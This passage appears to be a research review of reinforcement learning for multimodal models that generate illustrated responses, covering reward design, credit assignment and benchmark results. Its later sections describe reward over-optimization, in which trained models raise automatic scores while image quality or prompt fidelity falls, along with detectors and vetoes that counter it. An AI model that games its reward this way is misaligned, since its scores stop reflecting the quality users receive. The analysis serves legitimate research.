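Here μ_old is the prediction of the model that generated the image, μ_new is the prediction of the model being trained, and s is the standard deviation of the added noise. The ratio exceeds 1 when training has moved the prediction closer to x.

*UniRL-Zero* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *UniGRPO* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combine this with ordinary GRPO for text. Each complete response receives a single reward, which is compared with the others in its group to give a weight called the advantage. This weight applies to every text token and every trained image step, making them all more likely if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

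Both teams average the loss separately over the text tokens and the image steps, so a picture does not outweigh a sentence just because it adds more terms to the loss, as it can in DPO with a token model.

Suppose a model writes four illustrated paella recipes, and the reward for each is the sum of a text score and a picture score, each from 0 to 1. The four rewards have a mean of 1.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.19.

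| Recipe | Text | Pictures | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if only text counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.60 | 1.67 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.53 | −1.00 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.07 | −0.33 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.00 | −0.33 |

Recipe A has the best text in the group, but training makes every sentence in it less likely because its pictures are poor. Training also makes every sentence in Recipe B more likely, even though its text is the worst.

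### What the two methods achieved

UniGRPO covers only the simplest mixed sequence, in which the model reasons about a prompt and then draws one picture. The reward is a score for how well the picture fits the prompt, given by a model trained on users' preferences about single images. Liu and colleagues started from a fine-tuned BAGEL and used a vision-language model to measure prompt fit on 150 prompts, with four pictures each. The score rose from 0.777 to 0.808 when they trained only the reasoning, to 0.821 when they trained only the image steps, and to 0.838 when they trained both. With 150 prompts, chance could explain part of the difference between the last two scores.

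UniRL-Zero also includes a longer sequence, in which the model draws a picture, comments on it and draws it again. The rewards are automatic: an object detector's score from the GenEval benchmark, similarity scores from CLIP, and points for correct format and correct yes-or-no verdicts. The model's GenEval score rose from 0.69 to 0.80 with training on images alone, and to 0.85 when the model also learned to reason first. Both the reward and the test used GenEval, but with different prompts.

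As a check, Wang and colleagues also rewarded pictures that compress to small JPEG files in one run and to large ones in another. File sizes fell in the first run and rose in the second, because GRPO raises whatever the reward measures, whether or not that is desirable.

The same thing can happen by accident. When Liu and colleagues trained without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the reward on new prompts rose at first and then fell, and the pictures became oversaturated. With the usual penalty, which gives little protection at the highest noise levels, grid-like patterns appeared by step 250. An equally strong penalty at every noise level, based on the squared change in the model's predicted direction, kept the pictures realistic.

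Training on mixed sequences also takes a lot of compute. Image generators usually run twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and amplify the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. Liu and colleagues dropped the second run during training and got similar or better final results. They also trained on only some of the image steps. *CLEAR* (2026), on answering questions about degraded images, trains on only one image step per response.

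Software has been another obstacle. *Beyond Generation and Accuracy* (2026), a paper on geometry problems, used a version of UniRL, a training framework separate from UniRL-Zero. In that version, a model could not write text, draw a picture, look at it and continue writing within one attempt.

### Which part earned the reward

The errors in the recipe example partly cancel over many groups, because good text does not always come with bad pictures. If the two scores vary independently, with the spreads in the table, the text score has a variance of 0.0225 and the whole reward has a variance of 0.13. The pictures add noise to the signal for the text, so the model needs nearly six times as many samples to learn as much about its writing as it would from the text score alone.

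In practice, the text and the images are not independent. If the text never specifies the pan, that omission is part of the cause when the pan changes, and a reward for the text alone would miss this. UniGRPO depends on this link because it rewards its reasoning text only through the picture. But this can also reward bad text when the picture is good. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model may draw well despite flawed reasoning, and they suggest scoring the reasoning separately.

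Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Interleaved Multi-Modal Reasoning as a Unified Decision Process*, measured the effect of adding separate scores. Their method, BRAID, trains BAGEL to draw intermediate pictures while it answers questions about images. Every part of the response shares the main reward, which is for a correct final answer. GPT-5.2, prompted as a judge, also scores each picture for accuracy, coherence, usefulness and whether it could mislead.

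| Training | Average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 62.0 |
| Then BRAID, with the image part frozen | 62.1 |
| Then BRAID, with only the final reward | 62.7 |
| Then BRAID, complete | 65.2 |

The shared reward alone produced only 0.7 points of the 3.2-point gain. These benchmarks grade only the answers, so the result shows that scoring each picture helped the model reason, but not that readers would prefer its illustrations.

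Some steps are harder than others, so scores for single steps also need a fair comparison. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), on a video-editing agent, describes comparing each action with the actions other attempts took at the same turn. Every token in an action still gets the same advantage, so one wrong sentence in a long instruction lowers the advantage for the rest of it.

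### Training one step at a time

Step rewards also make it possible to train without generating complete responses. *InterleaveThinker* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds two agents to an image generator without changing the generator's weights. A planner writes all the text and the image instructions at the start. A critic checks each image and rewrites the instruction if the image fails, for up to five rounds. One response can take more than 25 calls to the generator, so a group of eight could take more than 200.

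The researchers therefore used GRPO only on the critic, training it on about 13,000 separate steps. Correct format accounts for 50% of the reward, and correctly judging whether the picture passes accounts for 10%. The other 40% depends on how much the picture's score rises after the critic rewrites the instruction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted to act as a judge, scores the pictures.

On UEval, supervised fine-tuning of both agents raised the average from 48.1 to 64.5, and reinforcement learning raised it to 66.3. The critic does not write the recipe's text, so all of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the images, whose score rose from 70.4 to 74.0. Without the reward for improving the picture, the average was 65.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted UEval's criteria, so the reward and the test may reflect some of the same preferences.

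Zheng and colleagues argue that if every step succeeds, the whole response does. This holds only if the plan is sound and the critic detects every relation between the pictures. Their critic receives only the current picture and the previous one, so it could miss gradual changes, such as a pan that gets slightly deeper in each picture. They did not train the planner with reinforcement learning, because rewards at the end of such long sequences are sparse and make training unstable.

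### Training on complete interleaved responses

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Unified Multimodal Interleaved Generation via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained VILA-U, a token model with 7 billion parameters, on sequences of text and pictures. VILA-U could not produce such sequences at first, so they began with supervised fine-tuning as a warm-up. The data had three parts:

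- 300,000 interleaved examples, made from video frames with captions, before-and-after pictures of actions, and illustrated stories
- 1 million examples of understanding images
- 1 million examples of generating images from text

The last two were meant to preserve VILA-U's existing capabilities. The interleaved part is much smaller than InterSyn, which has 1.8 million examples that developers can use for the same kind of training.

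For GRPO, the team used another 100,000 examples from the same interleaved sources, with groups of four responses. The reward is the sum of three scores. LLaVA-Critic, a trained judge, scores the text. ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences about single generated images, scores the images. A rule checks that the response marks its text and images correctly.

An example from the paper shows the credit problem again. One response scores 0.75 for text, 0.54 for images and 1 for format, for a total of 2.29. Another scores 0.95, 0.76 and 0, for a total of 1.71. The second has better text and images, but training would make all of it less likely because its total is lower.

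The team also added rewards for each step, where a step is one stretch of text or one picture. After normalizing these rewards, they give each step the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Suppose a recipe's steps have these rewards:

| Step | Normalized reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| First text | 1 | 1 − 2 + 1 + 1 = 1 |
| First picture | −2 | −2 + 1 + 1 = 0 |
| Second text | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
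| Second picture | 1 | 1 |

The bad first picture no longer lowers the credit given to the steps after it. But the good steps that follow cancel its own penalty, so training doesn't discourage it. A bad last picture would still lower the credit given to every step before it. This rule makes sense when early steps determine how well later ones can turn out, and less sense when the steps are largely separate.

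Nie and colleagues added the rewards one after another:

| Training | MMIE (0 to 100) | InterleavedBench (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.51 |
| Warm-up | 53.3 | 1.97 |
| Warm-up, then GRPO with the format reward | 53.6 | 2.05 |
| Text reward added | 54.6 | 2.30 |
| Image reward added | 57.8 | 2.79 |
| Step rewards added | 59.5 | 3.13 |

The image reward brought the largest gain on both benchmarks, although the order in which the team added the rewards may have affected the size of each gain. The format reward alone changed little, so most of the improvement after the warm-up probably came from better content rather than from supplying missing pictures. Supplying missing pictures could have explained Chameleon's gain in the experiment by Ji and colleagues. Automatic judges scored both benchmarks, and the paper reports no comparison by people.

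Group size also mattered. With two responses per prompt instead of four, the scores were 55.1 and 2.27. In a group of two, the advantages are 1 and −1 unless the rewards are equal, so a reward difference of 0.01 has the same effect as a difference of 1. When the team also removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the scores fell to 53.0 and 1.72, worse than the warm-up alone.

None of these rewards compares one picture with another, so ImageReward could give top scores to a steel pan in one step and a casserole in the next, even if both should show the same pan.

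### Training only the next picture

For *IntReal*, Yu and colleagues collected 100,000 real interleaved examples with about 538,000 images. They kept around a tenth of what they gathered, because one bad part excluded even a long example. They set 600 examples aside for testing and used the rest to fine-tune BAGEL and SenseNova-U1, an open unified model with a version made for interleaved output.

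The model was then trained with reinforcement learning on 10,000 selected examples. It received real text and pictures up to some point, generated the next picture, and was rewarded for that picture alone. This avoids the credit problem, because only one part varies, but this stage doesn't train the model to write the text or to continue from its own flawed pictures.

The benchmark has five measures of complete responses and two of the next picture in a real context. The table shows the results for SenseNova-U1:

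| Measure (0 to 100) | Original | After SFT | After SFT and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness of the text | 21.8 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| Logic of the text | 67.3 | 71.8 | 70.5 |
| Look of the images | 79.6 | 75.1 | 78.5 |
| Variety between adjacent images | 88.4 | 87.1 | 93.3 |
| Requested number of images | 95.3 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Fit of the next image to its context | 87.3 | 83.0 | 85.6 |
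| Likeness of the next image's subject to the real one | 63.4 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| Average | 71.9 | 72.3 | 73.8 |

SFT raised the score for text richness by 29% in relative terms, or about six points, but lowered the scores for the images' appearance by 5.7% and their fit to the context by 4.9%. Reinforcement learning then recovered about three quarters of the loss in appearance and three fifths of the loss in fit, while preserving most of the gains in the text.

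Yu and colleagues describe a reward with three parts: an image-quality score from a model called RALI, a comparison of image features, and a checklist of what the context requires. But according to their training settings, only BAGEL was trained with all three, while SenseNova-U1 was trained with the RALI score alone. The benchmark also uses RALI to measure image quality, so SenseNova-U1's recovery on that measure mainly confirms that training raised the score it optimized.

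The better fit to context is more informative because SenseNova-U1's reward did not include it and a different model evaluated it. Yu and colleagues also observed that text and images matched better as the pictures improved in quality and showed objects more faithfully. Variety rose to 93.3 without any reward for image similarity, if the reported settings are complete. Reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint slightly before the end of SFT, which may account for a small part of the change.

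The automatic measures agreed with experts in 83.3% of 750 comparisons. Those comparisons were between responses from different models, which judges usually find easier to compare than two responses from the same model.

### Where the rewards came from

| System | What reinforcement learning trained | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| UniRL-Zero | Reasoning, comments and images | Image metrics and rules |
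| UniGRPO | Reasoning and one image | Human preferences about single images |
| VILA-U, trained by Nie and colleagues | Interleaved responses | A trained judge, human preferences about single images, and a format rule |
| InterleaveThinker | The critic's verdicts and instructions | A prompted judge and a format rule |
| BRAID | Text and images that lead to an answer | Correct answers and a prompted judge |
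| SenseNova-U1 in *IntReal* | The next image | An image-quality metric |
| BAGEL in *IntReal* | The next image | Two image metrics and a checklist |

None of these systems learned from people's choices between complete illustrated responses. Their results are good evidence that automatic rewards can improve automatic scores, but much weaker evidence that training on human preferences about mixed responses would help.

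When Nie and colleagues replaced ImageReward with CLIP's similarity score, the result fell from 59.5 to 56.9 on MMIE and from 3.13 to 2.58 on InterleavedBench. Human preferences about single images therefore seem to help interleaved training, although ImageReward and CLIP differ in other ways too.

Direct evidence is scarce and mixed. Ji and colleagues used preferences about text with images in PPO, but Chameleon got worse with ordinary preference pairs and improved only with pairs made from written feedback. The most convincing case is VA-Judger, which learned largely from people's choices between complete clips of video with sound. It was then used to train a generator whose clips people preferred. Nobody has reported a comparable test on illustrated recipes.

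## Whether gains spread to other abilities and hold under another judge

Training that improves one ability of a unified model can weaken another. In *IntReal*, for example, fine-tuning made the text richer but the images less attractive. A score can also rise only because the model has adapted to the scorer. The evidence below on both problems comes from single images and text answers, not from illustrated recipes.

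### Training generation and understanding together

In *Co-Reinforcement Learning for Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Jiang, Si and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a small version of Janus-Pro to generate images and answer questions about images. In a pilot, they compared training each task separately, merging the weights of two separately trained models, alternating between the tasks, and training both at once. Joint training worked best. Separate training helped less than they expected, especially with image generation, and training on one task could harm the other.

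The full method, CoRL, begins with 22,000 samples, each with a photograph, a prompt for drawing an image and a question about the photograph. The model makes eight attempts per sample, each with one image and one written answer. GRPO adds the two rewards and applies a single advantage to both outputs. The problem of assigning credit is worse here than in an illustrated recipe, because the image and the answer respond to different requests.

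In a second stage, Jiang and colleagues trained separate copies for images, multiple-choice questions and open questions. The table compares the full method with this separate training alone.

| Training | Images (GenEval) | Broad knowledge (MMMU) | Visual mathematics (WeMath) | Logic (LogicVista) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 36.3 | 5.9 | 23.9 |
| Separate only | 75.1 | 39.6 | 15.8 | 29.5 |
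| Joint, then separate | 77.3 | 42.3 | 21.1 | 34.5 |

The models in the last row had an extra stage of training, so joint training may not explain all of the improvement. On WeMath, the joint stage alone scored 14.0, slightly less than separate training. Replacing the joint stage with supervised fine-tuning on a larger dataset gave 22.5, slightly more than the full method, although images improved less. The scores in each trained row come from different specialized copies, so they don't show that one model can keep all the gains. Still, images and answers both improved, whereas in the DPO experiments by Rao and Rachuri, adding image pairs cancelled the gain in answers.

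*UniRL* (Mao, Yang and Shou, 2025) trains Show-o and Janus, the predecessor of Janus-Pro, on images the models generate themselves. For example, a model draws "a photo of three vases" and then answers a question about how many items the picture contains. Whether the answer is correct guides the training of both drawing and answering.

Mao and colleagues also measured the imbalance between a model's ability to draw images and its ability to answer questions about them. They counted how often a model answered correctly about images it had drawn correctly, and how often it drew a correct image for a prompt after answering correctly about another model's picture of the same prompt.

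| Model and training | Correct images (GenEval) | Correct answers | Correct answer, given a correct image | Correct image, given a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o, original | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Show-o, SFT | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Show-o, GRPO | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Janus, original | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Janus, GRPO | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

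GRPO raised all four measures for both models, but the last two would have risen even if each ability had improved independently. For Show-o, they rose by 0.10 and 0.11, about as much as the separate scores for answers (0.08) and images (0.11). The evidence of closer coordination is somewhat better for Janus, because its answers about its own correct images improved by 0.09 and its answers in general by 0.04.

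SFT improved Show-o's images most but cut its accuracy at naming a single object from 0.99 to 0.08, a drop Mao and colleagues attribute to overfitting. GRPO avoided this collapse, but Show-o's score still fell from 79.8 to 78.1 on POPE, a test of recognising objects, and from 26.7 to 25.9 on MMMU. The gains covered the features in the training questions, such as colour and position, but did not spread to these broader tests. Mao and colleagues did not train a version on only one task, so we can't tell from their results whether either task helped the other.

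### A new ability, or an existing one made reliable?

In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL to correct its own pictures. The model draws an image, describes what is wrong with it, writes an instruction for changing it and draws again, up to three times. It learned this format through SFT on 29,529 examples produced by other models. GRPO then compared sixteen repair sequences that started from the same first image, so a lucky first image could not make one sequence look better than another. The reward came mainly from GenEval's own scoring software.

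| Training | First image (GenEval) | Final image (GenEval) | Wrong first images repaired | Correct first images spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 71 | – | – |
| SFT | 70 | 72 | 20.6% | 6.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 73 | 84 | 64.9% | 8.8% |

The repair rounds account for 9 of the 12 points gained over SFT. The other 3 came from better first images, a difference small enough to be chance. Better writing led to better pictures. Training only the text part with GRPO gave a final score of 78, compared with 73 for training only the image part and 84 for training both. Fan and colleagues also ran a test that changed only the instruction and kept the image, the drawing weights and the random noise the same. Instructions from the GRPO-trained model repaired 48% of wrong images, compared with 21% for those from the SFT model.

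Two measurements suggest that GRPO mostly made existing abilities more reliable. In the first, Fan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from BAGEL's internal values whether an image was correct. The classifier ranked a correct image above an incorrect one about 80% of the time before BAGEL had any further training and 82% after GRPO. BAGEL's internal values therefore already contained information about whether an image was correct, although this doesn't prove that BAGEL used it.

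The second measurement compared how often a single attempt repaired a wrong image with how often at least one of sixteen attempts did. Early in GRPO, these rates were 23% and 78%. In the second half of training, they were 70% and 97%. Most of the improvement thus came from the model more reliably repairing images it could already sometimes repair.

For the remaining 22% of images, sixteen attempts are too few to tell whether training added an ability or only made a rare success more common. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all sixteen will fail 72% of the time.

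Counting did not benefit from the repairs. The reward for counting tasks stayed flat throughout GRPO, and the trained model's accuracy was 67.5% both before and after its repair rounds. In one case, the first picture correctly showed four giraffes, but the model counted three and added a fifth.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Over-optimization means that training keeps raising a reward after the quality it is supposed to measure has started to fall. Suppose the value to people of a paella photograph with x garnishes is 6x − x², which is highest at three garnishes. A reward model trained only on photographs with up to three garnishes might give a score of 3x, because more garnishes were always better in its data. The value and the reward are both 9 at three garnishes, but at six the reward is 18 and the value is 0.

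A model can improve mostly on the test it trains for. In *Read It Back*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator SD3.5 with GenEval's own score as the reward. That score rose by 13.0 points, while four other measures rose by only 0.6 to 5.7. With a different reward, GenEval rose by 5.9 points and the other four by 4.6 to 12.6.

Fan and colleagues also used GenEval's scorer for both the reward and the main test, though with different prompts. But their model improved on three benchmarks that use other scorers too. On WISE, which tests world knowledge and is judged by GPT-4o, it scored 74, compared with 55 for the original BAGEL. When they used GRPO to train BAGEL's image generation directly, its GenEval score rose from 71 to 76, but its WISE score fell to 54.

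### Combining rewards

Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, found over-optimization when they trained FLUX.2-dev, an image generator, on human preferences alone. They trained their reward model on about 5 million votes from a website run by their company, Arena, where people compare images without knowing which models made them. The reward kept rising as FLUX.2-dev trained, but the images left out more and more of what the prompts requested. The same thing happened with PickScore, an older reward model. When they rewarded only the requested content, the images lost detail and sometimes the requested style.

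Ban and colleagues therefore combined several signals. One checklist tests whether the requested content is present, and another penalizes unrequested additions. A gate applies the second checklist only to strict prompts, such as a request for a logo with no background. A request for a country road in an Impressionist style is not strict, so the model can add flowers without penalty.

They then examined 205 failures of the resulting model and built detectors for two ways of exploiting the preference reward: garbled lettering, and a photographic look when the prompt specifies another style. The detectors work as a veto:

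safe preference reward = z − v × max(z, 0)

Here z is the normalized preference reward, and v is 1 if a detector finds a relevant fault and 0 otherwise. A fault lowers a reward of 1.5 to 0 but leaves a reward of −0.5 unchanged. Avoiding the fault adds no bonus, so the model can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detector.

The table shows how often two judges preferred the trained model's images to those of the original FLUX.2-dev. The 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points.

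| Reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Requested content only | 36.6 | 36.7 |
| Preference and requested content | 58.9 | 55.7 |
| Also penalizing additions, on every prompt | 60.5 | 55.6 |
| Also penalizing additions, on strict prompts only | 64.2 | 56.2 |
| The previous row, with detectors as an extra reward | 52.6 | 47.3 |
| The same, with detectors as a veto | 63.5 | 56.7 |
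| Average of the strict-prompt and veto models' weights | 66.0 | 57.2 |

The gate for strict prompts added 3.7 points with Gemini as the judge but only 0.6 with GPT-5.4. It added 6 and 11 points when PickScore supplied the preference reward, so it seems to help, though the amount varies a lot. Using the detectors as an extra reward lowered the win rate. Using them as a veto avoided this, but the model did no better than the one without detectors. The two models failed on largely different prompts, which may be why averaging their weights gave the highest score.

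Gemini's figures probably overstate the gains. Ban and colleagues used Gemini to choose the best of five checkpoints on the same 1,000 prompts, and other Gemini models wrote the checklists. The final model scored 7 points above an even split under GPT-5.4, compared with 16 under Gemini. However, the PickScore version scored about 62% under both judges.

Visitors to Arena also compared the models' images in blind votes. The final model scored 1,202 and the original 1,133. On the usual Elo scale, this 69-point lead implies a win rate of about 60% (a lead of d points implies 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))), which is between the two judges' estimates. This is strong evidence of a real improvement, at least for Arena's users. Their earlier votes had trained the reward model, so other people might see less improvement.

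### A model that scores its own images

Huang and colleagues' SpectraReward needs no preference labels. A multimodal model looks at a generated image, and the reward measures how well it can predict the original prompt:

reward = (1/n) Σ log p(xₜ | image, earlier tokens)

Here xₜ is the t-th of the n prompt tokens. If the prompt asks for two cats and the picture shows five, the word "two" becomes less likely and the reward falls. In Self-SpectraReward, the unified model that drew the image also calculates the reward.

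A particular risk of having a model score its own images is that it can make the same mistake in both drawing and scoring. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, a model that counts one too few would give a higher reward to an image of five than to a correct image of four. Training could then reinforce the error. Model judges also tend to favour their own outputs. Huang and colleagues see an advantage in using the same model for both tasks, because the scorer is well matched to the kind of images the model draws.

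They tested this on BAGEL, using the same reward formula with different scorers. TIIF-Bench tests how well an image follows instructions.

| Scorer | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short prompts | TIIF-Bench, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| BAGEL itself | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |

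BAGEL did about as well with its own scores as with those of the best external model. An object detector scored GenEval and GPT-4.1 scored TIIF-Bench, so the gains also hold under judges other than BAGEL. But these benchmarks mainly measure how well an image follows its prompt. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not directly cover aesthetics or safety.

Reward models trained on human preferences did worse. BAGEL reached 83.4 on GenEval with HPSv3 and 83.7 with UnifiedReward. But those runs used a different reinforcement learning algorithm from the one used with Self-SpectraReward. With another reward, switching to the Self-SpectraReward runs' algorithm raised the GenEval score from 85.0 to 88.0, so the algorithm may account for much of the gap.

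### What an independent test needs

A sound test of a trained model has three parts:

- **An unrelated judge.** It should come from a different model family than the reward, and it should have no role in choosing the checkpoint or writing the criteria.
- **Blind human comparison of whole responses.** People should see complete answers from the original and trained models in random order. If people really prefer the trained model 55% of the time, about 800 independent comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting it.
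- **Text-only and understanding tasks.** These should include requests that need no picture, such as how long a paella should rest, to check whether the model has started adding images unnecessarily.

| Method | Scorer unrelated to the reward | Blind human comparison | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRL | Yes | No | Understanding, but not text-only tasks |
| UniRL | Yes, though the training prompts follow GenEval's categories | No | Understanding, but not text-only tasks |
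| Reflection training | On three of four benchmarks | No | No |
| Combined rewards | Yes, with GPT-5.4 | Yes, on single images | Not applicable, since the models only draw |
| Self-SpectraReward | Yes | No | No |

None of the five studies had people compare complete mixed responses. Arena's voters could judge whether a picture of a pan looked good and matched its prompt, but not whether the same pan appeared in the next step of the recipe.
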